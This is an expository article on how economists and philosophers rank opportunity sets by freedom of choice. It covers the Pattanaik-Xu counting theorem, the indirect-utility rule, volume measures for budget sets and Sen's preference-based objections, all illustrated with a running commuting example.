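# Ranking opportunity sets and the value of freedom of choice

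## Menus of options and how to compare them

An opportunity set, or menu, is a set of options from which a person can pick exactly one, such as the jobs open to a school-leaver or the bundles of goods a shopper can afford. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have asked when one menu gives a person more freedom of choice than another, and whether that freedom has any value beyond that of the best option on the menu. They usually write down conditions, called axioms, that a ranking of menus ought to meet, and then work out which rankings meet them all. The subject belongs partly to political philosophy and partly to welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges how well off people are under different policies.

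Jones and Sugden proposed the first axioms of this kind in *Evaluating choice* (1982). In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a lecture to the European Economic Association, Sen asked whether modern economics had been right to drop the idea that freedom matters for its own sake, and he returned to the question in later essays. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu showed that the only way of ranking menus that satisfies three plausible-looking axioms is to count the options. They called this principle naive, and much of the later literature tries to avoid it. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001), Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik report that Pattanaik and Xu had not known of Jones and Sugden's article, which already contained one of Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms.

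### Options, menus and rankings

In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) defines a menu as a set of feasible options that are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so the person ends up with exactly one. An option is feasible if the person can choose it or if circumstances force it on them. In Gustafsson's example, someone who may buy insurance or go without faces the menu {buy insurance, skip insurance}, while someone who has to buy it faces {buy insurance}. Going without therefore counts as an option wherever it is possible, and a menu with a single option represents having no choice.

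Here is an example small enough to check by hand. A person leaving work has at most four ways of getting home: the train, a red car, a blue car that differs from the red one only in colour, and hopping home on one leg. (The hopping comes from Sen, who used it against the practice of counting options.) The person prefers the train to the red car, the red car to the blue car, and the blue car to hopping. Every non-empty selection from the four options is a possible menu, which makes fifteen, but four of them are enough to bring out most of the disagreements:

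- M1 = {train, red car}
- M2 = {red car, blue car}
- M3 = {train}
- M4 = {hopping home on one leg}

A freedom ranking is a relation ≽ between menus, where A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom of choice as menu B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, then A offers strictly more freedom, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the menus offer equal freedom, written A ~ B. The ranking is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. It is complete if, for any two menus A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. Economists call a ranking an ordering if it is transitive and complete and every menu ranks at least as high as itself.

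Transitivity is hard to give up. Gustafsson argues that it comes with the logic of comparatives, so "at least as good freedom of choice as" has to behave like "at least as tall as". Completeness is harder to justify. On the most cautious ranking available, A ≽ B only if A contains every option in B. Hardly anyone would object to its verdicts, since, as Foster (2010) remarks in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, few people would argue that an extra option makes a person less free. But it ranks only one of the six pairs among the four menus, M1 and M3, because M1 contains M3. Ranking the other five pairs requires something more, such as the number of options or somebody's preferences, and these additions raise difficulties.

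### Who makes the final choice

Barberà and colleagues open their survey by asking how someone who prefers x to y might rank the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. They find that six different answers make sense, depending on how x or y comes about. If x is the train and y is the red car, then {x} is M3 and {x, y} is M1.

| Ranking | A situation that fits it |
|---|---|
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Chance picks the outcome, and the person goes by expected utility |
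| {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y} | Chance picks the outcome, and the person goes by the worst that could happen |
| {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | The person picks, and cares only about the thing picked |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | The person picks, and also values having the choice |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y} | The person picks, and the ranking concerns freedom alone |
| {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y} | The person gets everything in the set, and both things are bad |

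Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If chance delivers the train with probability p and the red car with probability 1 − p, then M1 = {x, y} is worth p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), where u measures how much the person likes each outcome. If the person prefers the train, this sum lies between u(y) and u(x) for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so they would rather have M3 than M1.

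Foster also considers a harsher variant, in which a mortal enemy picks from the person's menu and always takes the worst option. The person now gets the red car from M1 and the blue one from M2, so the order of the four menus is M3 ≻ M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M4. (The order is the same if chance picks and the menus are ranked by expected utility.) When an enemy picks, an extra option can hurt the person. Foster comments that the ranking in the case of chance would not be much of a freedom ranking, and he is surely right.

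The last row of the table belongs to a different problem. Barberà and colleagues mention committees of variable size, where having two undesirable candidates on the committee may be worse than having either one alone. By contrast, a person gets only one option from a menu.

When the person chooses from the menu, the disagreement comes down to whether {x, y} ranks above {x} or ties with it, and whether {x} ranks above {y} when neither offers a choice. A person who expects to take the train anyway may see no gain in M1 over M3. A person who is unsure today which of the two options will look better tonight has a reason to want M1 that is unrelated to valuing freedom.

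### The indirect-utility rule

The standard answer in economics is that {x, y} ties with {x} and that both beat {y}. The general form of this answer is the indirect-utility rule, which ranks menus only by the best option on each, judged by the chooser's own preferences. Let R stand for "the chooser finds at least as good as", and let max(A) be the option in A that the chooser likes best. Then

A ≽ B if and only if max(A) R max(B).

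The best option is the train on M1 and M3, the red car on M2, and hopping, the only option, on M4. So M1 ~ M3 ≻ M2 ≻ M4. Foster expresses the rule numerically by scoring each menu by the number of conceivable options that its best option beats or equals. With four ways of getting home, M1 and M3 score 4, M2 scores 3 and M4 scores 1. Only the order of the scores is meaningful, so the gap of two between M2 and M4 does not measure how much worse hopping is than the red car.

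The rule takes its name from consumer theory, where the indirect utility function gives the highest utility a consumer can reach at given prices and income. A consumer's budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods the consumer can afford, is a menu, and economists value it by the bundle the consumer chooses from it. Sen points out that under standard theory the consumer therefore loses nothing when the budget set shrinks, as long as the chosen bundle remains affordable. This holds even if every other bundle disappears and the consumer has no choice at all.

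The rule became the default because it ranks every pair of menus, requires no information beyond the preferences economists already use to explain behaviour, and fits the sensible thought that people want options in order to get something good out of them. The economist David Kreps proved that an ordering of menus is the indirect-utility ranking for some preference over options exactly when A ≽ B implies A ~ A ∪ B, where A ∪ B is the menu that pools the options of both. To accept the rule, then, a person has to believe that adding a menu no better than the one they have gains them nothing.

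One half of the theorem is immediate. If the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B, the combined menu contains nothing better than the best option in A.

For the other half, suppose an ordering of menus meets the condition, and define a preference over single options by letting x R y whenever {x} ≽ {y}. Let a be the best option in any given menu under this preference, and add the other options to {a} one at a time. Since {a} ≽ {b}, the condition gives {a} ~ {a, b}. Since {a} ≽ {c}, transitivity gives {a, b} ≽ {c}, and the condition then gives {a, b} ~ {a, b, c}. Repeating this step for the remaining options shows that every menu ties with the menu that holds only its best option, which is the indirect-utility rule.

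The dispute over the rule can therefore be treated as a dispute over Kreps's condition. In the example, if the train alone is at least as good a menu as the red car alone, the condition implies that adding the red car to the train makes the menu neither better nor worse. Anyone who accepts that premise but thinks M1 is even slightly better than M3, for any reason, has to reject the condition.

Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. In one world it is the only occupation open to her. In another she chooses it from a broad range of attractive occupations. The indirect-utility rule ranks the two worlds equally, but many people will feel that they are not equal. Barberà and colleagues distinguish two ways of defending this feeling. One is that the economist describes the options too narrowly, so the utility of what Jill chooses measures only part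 of her well-being, and having had a choice is another part. The other is that freedom matters apart from anyone's well-being. A defender of the rule can fairly ask, as Foster himself does, what purpose the other occupations serve if Jill's preferences are fixed and known, so that everyone can predict her choice with certainty.

### How much freedom, and how much it is worth

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a ranking is meant to measure how much freedom a menu offers or how much that freedom is worth to the person who has it. Sen complains that economists confuse the two when they assume that a person's freedom has not changed unless the person's choice has. He calls this a non sequitur. Losing options you would never have taken may not damage your real interests, but that is a claim about the value of freedom, and it leaves open how much freedom you have lost.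 He separates both questions from a third, how far freedom should count in judging what is good for society.

M3 and M4 show the difference best. Each has only one option, so neither offers any freedom of choice, and there is a strong case for ranking them equal on that measure. This is the reasoning behind the ranking {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y}, in which the two single-option menus tie even though the person prefers x. But a tie in worth looks absurd, since one person takes the train home and the other hops. Amount and worth can also differ when a menu grows. Gustafsson allows that adding a clearly inferior option may increase the amount of freedom in some trivial sense, but denies that it adds to the freedom's intrinsic value, meaning its value in itself, apart from what it brings about.

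Some writers use the term "effective freedom" for freedom that has some value. Barberà and colleagues point out that the term is empty until one has said what the value consists in, and accounts range from getting what one wants to developing one's powers of judgement. The indirect-utility rule is one such account, on which a menu's value is the utility it lets the person reach, given their present preferences. In *Freedom of Opportunity*, Ryan (2012) places rules based on the number, range or diversity of options under the extent of freedom, and the indirect-utility rule under its instrumental value, the value it has as a means to something else. On this reading, a rule that counts options and a rule that goes by the best one need not contradict each other, but they conflict when someone proposes either as the measure of freedom that policy should care about.

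### Taking the menu as given

None of these rules takes into account how a menu came about. M3 contains only the train, perhaps because the person never learned to drive, cannot afford a car, or has a licence that the state refuses to recognise. A rule that ranks plain menus must rank M3 the same in all three cases.

Barberà and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a person who cannot have a career in football. In one version, the state bans black people from football teams and the person is black. In the other, a physical handicap rules the career out. The two menus of careers are identical, yet it is reasonable to think that the ban takes away more freedom. The example draws on a distinction Sen takes from Isaiah Berlin between positive freedom, which is what a person can actually do or achieve, and negative freedom, which is the absence of restraints that other people or the state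 impose. Sen gives the opposite case of a worker who goes hungry because wages are low, although nobody has stopped him from looking for better pay. This worker may have lost no negative freedom.

The philosopher Martin van Hees tried to repair the omission by ranking pairs of sets instead of single menus. One set holds the options that are technically feasible for the person, and the other holds the feasible options that no human being or institution has ruled out. He examined three ways of comparing such pairs, by the number of permitted options, by the number of feasible options that are forbidden (with fewer ranking higher), and by the share of feasible options that are permitted. Suppose the only careers are football, teaching and law. A person banned from football has three feasible careers, two of them permitted, while a person whose handicap prevents football has two, both permitted.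 The two people tie on the number of permitted options. The banned person has one forbidden option and the other has none, and their shares are two thirds and one. Two of the three measures therefore match intuition about the football example, but only because van Hees has recorded why the option is missing.

Most of the literature considers only plain menus. Barberà and colleagues warn that this starting point passes over some difficult questions, including what a person's menu is when the outcome depends on what other people choose, but they do not think these questions have to be settled before ranking anything.

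## Counting the options

With the menus taken as given, the simplest way to compare two of them is to count what is on them. This is the cardinality rule:

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A. Among the four menus for getting home, M1 and M2 have two options each and M3 and M4 have one, so M1 ~ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4. The rule ignores what the options are, and for that reason it looks too crude to take seriously. It is hard to dismiss, though, because Pattanaik and Xu derived it from three conditions that sound harmless one at a time:

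- No-choice axiom: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. For all options x and y, {x} ~ {y}.
- Simple expansion monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. For any two different options x and y, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Strong independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, never changes how they rank. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

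The no-choice axiom rests on the idea that a person with one option has no choice to make, whatever the option is. Simple expansion monotonicity rests on the same idea, since adding a second option gives the person some choice. The case for strong independence is that each option contributes separately to freedom. If M1 and M2 both contain the red car, it should not affect which of them offers more freedom, so the comparison should depend only on the train and the blue car.

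Pattanaik and Xu proved that a transitive ranking of all the menus that can be formed from a finite set of options satisfies the three axioms if and only if it is the cardinality rule. They did not need to assume that the ranking is complete, because completeness follows from the axioms.

### The proof

Counting satisfies the axioms. All single-option menus have the same number of options, a two-option menu has more than a single-option menu, and adding an option that is in neither of two menus raises both counts by one, so their ranking doesn't change. Proving that only counting satisfies the axioms takes two steps. The proof here is a slightly rearranged version of the one Barberà and colleagues give.

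The first step is to show that menus of equal size tie. Menus with one option tie by the no-choice axiom. Suppose that all menus with n options tie. Let A and B be two menus with n + 1 options each, and let x be any option in A.

If x is also in B, removing it from both leaves two menus with n options each, so they tie. By strong independence, they still tie when x is put back, so A ~ B. For example, M1 and M2 tie because removing the red car leaves {train} and {blue car}, which tie by the no-choice axiom.

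If x is not in B, then B must contain some option y that A lacks, since the two menus are the same size. Let H be the menu formed by replacing y with x in B. H and A share x, so A ~ H by the argument just given. H also shares an option with B, because B has at least two options and only one was replaced. So H ~ B by the same argument, and A ~ B by transitivity.

For example, let A be M1 = {train, red car} and let B be {blue car, hopping}, which share no options. Take the red car as x and hopping as y. Then H is {blue car, red car}, which is M2. M1 ties with M2 because they share the red car, and M2 ties with B because they share the blue car. So a person who can take the train or drive the red car has as much freedom as a person who can drive the blue car or hop.

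The second step deals with menus of different sizes. Suppose A has more options than B, and let F be a part of A with as many options as B. By the first step, F ~ B. Let f be an option in F and g an option in A that is not in F. By simple expansion monotonicity, {f, g} ≻ {f}. By strong independence, this ranking still holds after we add the other options of F to both sides, one at a time, so F ∪ {g} ≻ F. By the same reasoning, adding each remaining option of A gives a strictly better menu, so A ≻ F by transitivity. Since F ~ B, it follows that A ≻ B.

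### What each axiom contributes

If any one axiom is dropped, other rules also satisfy the rest. The table shows one such rule for each axiom.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that then becomes possible | The four menus |
|---|---|---|
| None | Count the options | M1 ~ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4 |
| No-choice axiom | Give each option a positive weight and add up the weights (here train 4, red car 3, blue car 2, hopping 1) | M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 |
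| Simple expansion monotonicity | Count the options, with fewer ranking higher | M3 ~ M4 ≻ M1 ~ M2 |
| Strong independence | Put all single-option menus at the bottom, and rank the rest by their best option | M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4 |

The first step of the proof shows that menus of equal size tie, and it does not use simple expansion monotonicity. A complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the other two axioms, the no-choice axiom and strong independence, can then take only three forms: more options are better, fewer options are better, or all menus tie. Simple expansion monotonicity only selects the first. The cardinality rule is crude in that it ignores what the options are, and this comes entirely from the other two axioms.

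Anyone who thinks that M1 offers more freedom than M2 therefore has to give up one of those two, because the short derivation of M1 ~ M2 leaves nothing else to reject. Sen gives up the no-choice axiom, which he criticises with his example of hopping home. Adding up weights is the natural way to do this while keeping strong independence, and it lets the train count for more than hopping. (Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derive weighted counting from the scarcity of things that several people want.) But weights do not solve the problem of the red and blue cars. In the table, the red car adds 3 whether the menu already has the blue car or only the train. Anyone who thinks that a second car of a different colour adds next to nothing has to reject strong independence, because the value of the second car then depends on what else is on the menu.

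The last row of the table ranks {blue car, hopping} above {train}, because it puts any menu that offers a choice above any that doesn't. This may be right as a ranking of how much freedom of choice the menus offer, but it is hard to believe as a ranking of how much they are worth to the person.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting naive, and claimed only that anyone who accepts the theorem's axioms has to count. They had also called the axioms plausible, so the result shows that three plausible axioms can jointly commit a person to a rule that few people would accept. According to Barberà and colleagues, most critics responded by looking for the faulty axiom. Pattanaik and Xu joined in, with later papers that ranked menus by the preferences a reasonable person might have and by how similar the options are.

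Counting also appears in work on inequality of opportunity. The economist Laurence Kranich wanted to compare how equal two people's menus are, and four axioms led him to use the difference between their numbers of options. One axiom, a relative of strong independence, requires that giving both people the same extra options leave the degree of equality unchanged. A person with one option and a person with two are then as unequal as a person with eleven and a person with twelve. Barberà and colleagues find this axiom less plausible than Kranich's requirement that widening only the larger menu reduces equality, and the example supports their view.

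A transfer of income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality as long as it does not reverse their positions. Efe Ok applied this idea to menus and showed that, on his formulation, it works only if menus are ranked by their number of options. Barberà and colleagues see this as a discouraging result for measuring unequal opportunity, since they find Ok's requirements appealing and counting too restrictive.

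### Counting against a list

The philosopher Hillel Steiner had defended a form of counting some years before the axioms appeared. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, starts from the observation that people readily call one person freer than another but hesitate when they try to give the grounds. He asks, for instance, whether a dirt farmer in the Appalachians really has more personal liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. His measure takes a finite list of actions and divides it into n actions that the person is free to take and n̄ actions that the person is not free to take. The person's freedom is then

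n / (n + n̄),

the share of the listed actions that are open to them.

If the list is the four ways of getting home, M1 and M2 score 2/4 and M3 and M4 score 1/4, the same order that counting gives. Adding a fifth way that none of the four menus includes, such as a helicopter, lowers the scores to 2/5 and 1/5 without changing the order. As long as everyone faces the same list, Steiner's ratio and the cardinality rule rank menus in the same order.

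The cardinality rule counts a person's options, while the ratio measure divides the number of actions the person is free to take by the number on a list. The two can disagree when the lists differ. A person who is free to take two actions out of two has a ratio of 1, while a person who is free to take three out of six has a ratio of 1/2, although the second person has more options. Using the ratio to compare people in different places or periods therefore requires someone to settle which actions belong on the list. The cardinality rule avoids part of this difficulty because it needs only the options each person has. But both measures depend on how finely the options are described. If a train leaves at six and at half past six, a set containing only the train might hold one option or two, and with two it would tie with any other two-option set under the cardinality rule.

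### The complete ranking closest to inclusion

Counting can also be defended as an approximation to inclusion, the ranking that compares two menus only when one contains the other. In the preprint *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) prove that the cardinality rule is the complete ranking closest to inclusion.

The result depends on what "closest" means. Nishimura and Ok compare rankings by the choices they lead to. When someone must take one menu from a collection, a menu is choosable if no other menu in the collection ranks strictly above it. The distance between two rankings is the number of menus that are choosable under exactly one of the two rankings, added up over every possible collection. Nishimura and Ok call this the top-difference metric.

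Suppose the collection consists of M1, M2, M3 and M4. Inclusion eliminates only M3, because M1 contains everything in M3 and more. M1, M2 and M4 are therefore choosable. Under the cardinality rule, only M1 and M2 are choosable. The inclusion and cardinality rankings differ over M4, so this collection adds 1 to the distance between them. Under the indirect-utility rule, M1 and M3 are choosable, because both contain the train. This ranking differs from inclusion over M2, M3 and M4, so the collection adds 3 to the distance between those two.

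Four ways of getting home make sixteen possible menus, including the empty one, and those menus form 65,535 nonempty collections. Nishimura and Ok prove that, for any finite number of options, the cardinality rule has a smaller total distance from inclusion than any other complete ranking.

Nishimura and Ok first prove that the closest complete ranking must agree with the incomplete one wherever that one compares two menus, so a menu that strictly contains another must rank strictly above it. They then consider a procedure that completes a ranking in layers. For inclusion, the first layer contains the menus that no other menu strictly contains, which is only the menu with every option. The second contains the menus that no remaining menu strictly contains, which are those that lack exactly one option, and so on until no menus remain. Menus in the same layer tie, and earlier layers rank above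 later ones. Each layer consists of the menus of one size, so the procedure produces the cardinality rule. The procedure does not always produce the closest complete ranking, but Nishimura and Ok give a condition under which it does and show that inclusion meets it, so the cardinality rule is the closest complete ranking to inclusion.

This result gives the cardinality rule only limited support. The metric depends only on which menus are strictly beaten, so it cannot distinguish two menus that tie from two menus that are unranked. A complete ranking that approximates inclusion under this metric should therefore have many ties, as long as they do not override inclusion, and the cardinality rule does. It ties M3 with M4 because inclusion does not rank them, which is no reason to think that a person who can only take the train is exactly as free as a person who can only hop. The theorem shouldn't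 change the mind of someone who regards the two as incomparable or ranks the train higher.

The choice of metric also matters. The standard alternative, the Kemeny-Snell-Bogart metric, counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree. With only two options, x and y, two complete rankings are closest to inclusion under this metric: {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} ≻ ∅, where ∅ is the empty menu, and the same ranking with x and y exchanged. Neither is the cardinality rule. Nishimura and Ok consider this metric too coarse for the purpose because all completions that strictly rank every previously unranked pair are equally close to the original ranking, however much they differ from one another. Their complaint is fair, but it concerns the metric's usefulness and does not settle whether unranked menus ought to count as tied.

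Nishimura and Ok's theorem implies that if a person has to choose between menus, and is willing to rely only on the principle that a menu is better than any smaller menu it contains, then counting options distorts those choices least. They say they do not mean this as an argument for using the cardinality rule in practice. They would expect people to pay the rule little attention if there is any reason to think that some options matter more than others.

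### Budgets and other infinite menus

Counting fails when menus are infinite, as they usually are in economics. If a shopper can buy any quantity of bread and milk within a budget, including fractions of a loaf, the budget set holds infinitely many bundles. Doubling the shopper's income doesn't change the number of bundles, in the sense of cardinality, so the richer shopper has no more freedom by this measure.

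Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, look for a substitute for counting. They treat each option as a bundle of n goods, or a point in n-dimensional space, and consider menus that are compact, meaning limited in extent and including their own boundaries. As Barberà and colleagues describe the result, four properties, one of which implies the no-choice axiom, guarantee that some additive measure represents the ranking. A measure is additive if the score of a menu made of separate pieces is the sum of their scores. Counting is additive, and so is volume (area, when there are two goods), which satisfies all four properties.

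Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, uses three axioms to single out ranking by volume for the ordinary budget sets of consumer theory, in which each good has a fixed price. Symmetry means that swapping the roles of two goods does not change the ranking. Monotonicity means that a budget set ranks above any smaller one inside it. Invariance of scaling effects means that multiplying the quantities of a good by the same positive number in both budget sets does not change their ranking.

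With two goods, a few lines are enough to see why the axioms lead to area. Write (a, b) for a commuter's budget that stretches to a train rides if all the money goes on the train, to b litres of petrol if it all goes on petrol, and to any mixture in between. This budget set is a triangle with area ab/2. Now compare (10, 90) with (40, 40):

1. By symmetry, (10, 30) ~ (30, 10).
2. Multiplying the petrol quantities by three gives (10, 90) ~ (30, 30), by invariance of scaling.
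3. By monotonicity, (40, 40) ≻ (30, 30), so (40, 40) ≻ (10, 90).

The areas, 800 and 450, give the same ranking. The same steps turn any budget (a, b) into an equally ranked one with both numbers equal to the square root of ab, so budgets are always ranked by area. With n goods, the volume is the product of the largest affordable quantity of each good, divided by n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n).

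The volume of a set depends on the units in which the goods are measured. If the unit of petrol is half a litre, the two areas become 900 and 1,600. The order stays the same because every budget's area doubles, and this is the reason for the scaling axiom. But the order is guaranteed to stay the same only when the change multiplies a scale by a constant. That is enough for loaves and litres, but not for everything people might want on the axes.

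Suppose one axis is a person's free time and the other is how far they can travel. One menu offers up to 6 hours and up to 1 kilometre, and another offers up to 2 hours and up to 2 kilometres, so their areas are 6 and 4. But someone could just as well measure mobility by the size of the region within reach, which grows with the square of the distance. Leaving out the constant π, the areas are then 6 and 8, and the order reverses although neither menu has changed.

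The choice of goods matters even more. Suppose the petrol station sells two brands at the same price, and someone lists them as separate goods. The commuter with (10, 90) now has a three-dimensional budget that allows at most 10 rides, 90 litres of one brand or 90 litres of the other, with a volume of 10 × 90 × 90 / 6 = 13,500. The commuter with (40, 40) has 40 × 40 × 40 / 6, which is about 10,667. The first commuter is now ahead, only because petrol is listed as two goods instead of one. This is the problem of the red and blue cars again, in a form that is harder to notice.

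Listing a good that nobody can buy is worse, because every budget then has no extent in that direction, so every volume is zero and all budgets tie. Likewise, if petrol disappears from one town, a commuter there who can afford up to a thousand train rides has an area of zero, the same as someone with a single bundle. Finite menus also have an area of zero, so the volume rule can replace counting for budgets but not for menus such as M1 and M3.

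Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, object to the symmetry axiom because it treats two mirror-image budgets as equal even for a person who cares much more about one of the goods. Together with the scaling axiom, it also implies that halving the price of petrol adds as much freedom as halving the price of train rides, even for someone who does not drive, because doubling the largest affordable quantity of any good doubles the volume. They propose weighting each point in the menu by how much the person values it, then adding up the weights over the whole volume. If all the weights are equal, this gives the plain volume, so their measure generalises volume much as weighted counting generalises counting.

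*On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments* (Vannucci and Savaglio, 2009) extends the analysis to a wider class of menus, including budget sets with curved or irregular boundaries. Vannucci and Savaglio conclude that only "quite unusual conditions" justify ranking freedom by volume, and suggest this may help explain why welfare economists have ignored it.

Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes "one and a half" of Xu's three axioms and drops volume. He fixes a ray from the origin, that is, the proportions in which a person buys the goods, and ranks budgets by how far along the ray they reach. If the proportion is one litre per train ride, the budget (10, 90) allows 9 rides and 9 litres, and (40, 40) allows 20 of each. At nine litres per ride, (10, 90) allows 5 rides and 45 litres, while (40, 40) allows 4 rides and 36 litres.

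Kolm's measure works better for the two brands of petrol, since splitting the same number of litres between them changes neither the cost nor the ranking. But the order of the two commuters depends on which ray is chosen. A ray of nine litres per ride suits a person who mostly drives, and choosing one ray over another seems hard to justify without considering what the people concerned want to buy.

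## Letting the chooser's own preferences count

Counting makes a person who can only take the train exactly as free as a person who can only hop. Sen argued in 1990 that this is absurd, and he extended the argument a year later. He imagines going home from the office on foot. In one case he may hop on one leg but may not walk, and in the other he may walk but may not hop. His argument has four steps:

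1. Each case leaves him one option, hopping in one and walking in the other.
2. He prefers walking, in the sense that he would walk if he could do either.
3. A person's effective freedom depends partly on whether they can do what they would choose to do.
4. So he has more effective freedom when he may only walk than when he may only hop.

The no-choice axiom makes the two cases equal, so anyone who accepts the conclusion must reject the axiom as a condition on effective freedom. The first two steps only describe the example, so the argument depends on the third. In the passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, Sen holds that effective freedom "cannot be disassociated from our preferences".

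Sen also objects to simple expansion monotonicity. Suppose he may walk home, and someone then gives him permission to hop as well. The axiom implies that he now has more freedom, but he can reasonably reply that permission to hop is no use to him.

This second argument is easy to push too far. If hopping adds nothing because he would never choose it, then the red car adds nothing for a person who would always take the train, and every menu is worth only as much as its best option. That is the indirect-utility rule, which Sen does not accept as a measure of freedom either. He therefore needs a reason to discount hopping that does not also discount the red car, presumably that hopping is a bad way to get home and the car is a decent one. In the running example, his position then comes to three verdicts:

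- {train} ≻ {hopping}
- {train, hopping} ~ {train}
- {train, red car} ≻ {train}

Counting gives only the last of these, and the indirect-utility rule gives only the other two.

A defender of counting can reply that Sen is ranking the value of freedom, while the axioms concern its amount. This reply saves the no-choice axiom but narrows what counting can be used for. A government deciding which of two menus to offer people will want to know that being confined to hopping is worse, and a measure of amount alone cannot show that.

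### The best option and the number of options

If both the quality and the number of options matter, there are two obvious ways to use them together. As Foster puts it, one can aggregate the two criteria into a single ranking or require them to agree. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu worked out rules of both kinds in 1994:

- Best option first: the menu with the better best option ranks higher, and if the best options are the same, the menu with more options ranks higher.
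- Number first: the menu with more options ranks higher, and if the numbers are the same, the menu with the better best option ranks higher.
- Agreement: A ≽ B only if A's best option is at least as good as B's and A has at least as many options.

| Rule | The four menus |
|---|---|
| Best option first | M1 ≻ M3 ≻ M2 ≻ M4 |
| Number first | M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 |
| Agreement | M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M4 and M1 ≻ M3 ≻ M4, with M2 and M3 unranked |

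The rules differ only over M2 and M3, that is, over whether the train alone is better than a choice between two cars. The axioms show why. Both tie-breaking rules satisfy simple expansion monotonicity and three further conditions:

- Weak extension rule: if the person prefers x to y, then {x} ≻ {y}.
- Simple indirect indifference principle: two menus with two options each tie if they have the same best option.
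- Best-element-conditional independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank, provided the new option is worse than the best option on each.

The weak extension rule generalizes Sen's conclusion about walking and hopping. Best-element-conditional independence weakens strong independence, which is necessary because strong independence conflicts with the other axioms. The weak extension rule gives {red car} ≻ {blue car}, so strong independence would give {train, red car} ≻ {train, blue car}. But the simple indirect indifference principle implies that these two menus are equally good.

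These four conditions settle five of the six pairs. Simple expansion monotonicity gives M1 ≻ M3, and the weak extension rule gives M3 ≻ M4. The same two axioms give M2 ≻ {red car} ≻ M4. Because {train} ≻ {red car}, adding the blue car, which is worse than both, to each set gives {train, blue car} ≻ {red car, blue car}. Since {train, blue car} ties with {train, red car}, M1 ≻ M2.

Only M2 and M3 remain, and the choice between them depends on which of two axioms we add. The indirect preference principle ranks the best option on a menu, taken alone, above all the others together, so {train} ≻ {red car, blue car}. Simple priority of freedom ranks any two options together above any single option that the person prefers to both, so {red car, blue car} ≻ {train}. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proved that adding the indirect preference principle to the other conditions leaves only the best-option-first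 rule, and that adding simple priority of freedom instead leaves only the number-first rule.

Neither rule is attractive as a general account. If no two options are tied, two menus have equally good best options only when they share that option, so the best-option-first rule ranks the train alone above any number of cars, however slight the preference for the train. The number-first rule ranks {blue car, hopping} above {train}. All three rules rank {train, hopping} above {train}, because the menus have the same best option and the first has more options. Their rankings match Sen's view of menus that contain only a bad option, but they still count adding a bad option to a good one as a gain.

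Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu also considered a rule that compares the menus' best options, then their second-best options, and so on until it finds a difference. If one menu runs out first, the longer menu ranks higher. This rule puts {train, red car} above {train, blue car, hopping}, whereas the best-option-first rule ranks them the other way. But adding hopping to the train still counts as a gain.

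### Two criteria as two voters

Dutta and Arunava Sen (1996), in *Ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems*, pointed out that this problem has the same form as one in the theory of voting. Kenneth Arrow looked for a way to combine voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for society. The method had to work whatever the voters' rankings were, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two alternatives by looking only at how voters rank those two. He proved that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets these conditions, meaning that one voter's strict preferences always prevail. For menus, the best option and the number of options take the place of two voters, and the person's overall ranking of menus takes the place of society's ranking.

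A simplified version of the argument needs only three menus. Suppose the overall ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose also that a menu ranks higher if one criterion favours it and the other does not oppose it, and that the result for any pair depends only on which menu each criterion favours. The menu {train} has a better best option than {red car, blue car} but fewer options. The same is true of {train} compared with {blue car, hopping}, so both comparisons must have the same result.

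If that result were a tie, {red car, blue car} would tie with {blue car, hopping} by transitivity. But these two menus have the same number of options, and the first menu's best option, the red car, is better than the second's, so they cannot tie. One criterion must therefore decide every conflict while the other only breaks ties, which leaves exactly the best-option-first and number-first rules.

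The parallel with Arrow's theorem is imperfect. The theorem covers every possible combination of voters' rankings, while here, as Barberà and colleagues note, there is a single fixed pair of criteria. Dutta and Sen also start from axioms about menus rather than from the two criteria. Still, the argument explains why attempts to balance quality against number tend to end up giving one of them priority.

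One way out is to let the result depend on how much better the best option is. Dutta and Sen considered rules that score a menu as

λ₁ × (number of conceivable options that its best option beats or equals) + λ₂ × (number of options on it),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights. M2 scores 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ and M3 scores 4λ₁ + λ₂, so M2 ranks higher if λ₂ is larger than λ₁, and M3 ranks higher if it is smaller. With equal weights they tie. The other five pairs keep the order they had under the agreement rule, whatever the weights.

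However, the trade-off depends on which options are conceivable. Suppose the person learns of a fifth way home, a bicycle, which they like less than the train but more than the red car. The train now ranks at least as high as five options, so with both weights equal to 1, M3 scores 6 and M2 still scores 5. M3 now ranks above M2, although neither menu contains the bicycle. Elections in which voters award points by position have the same defect.

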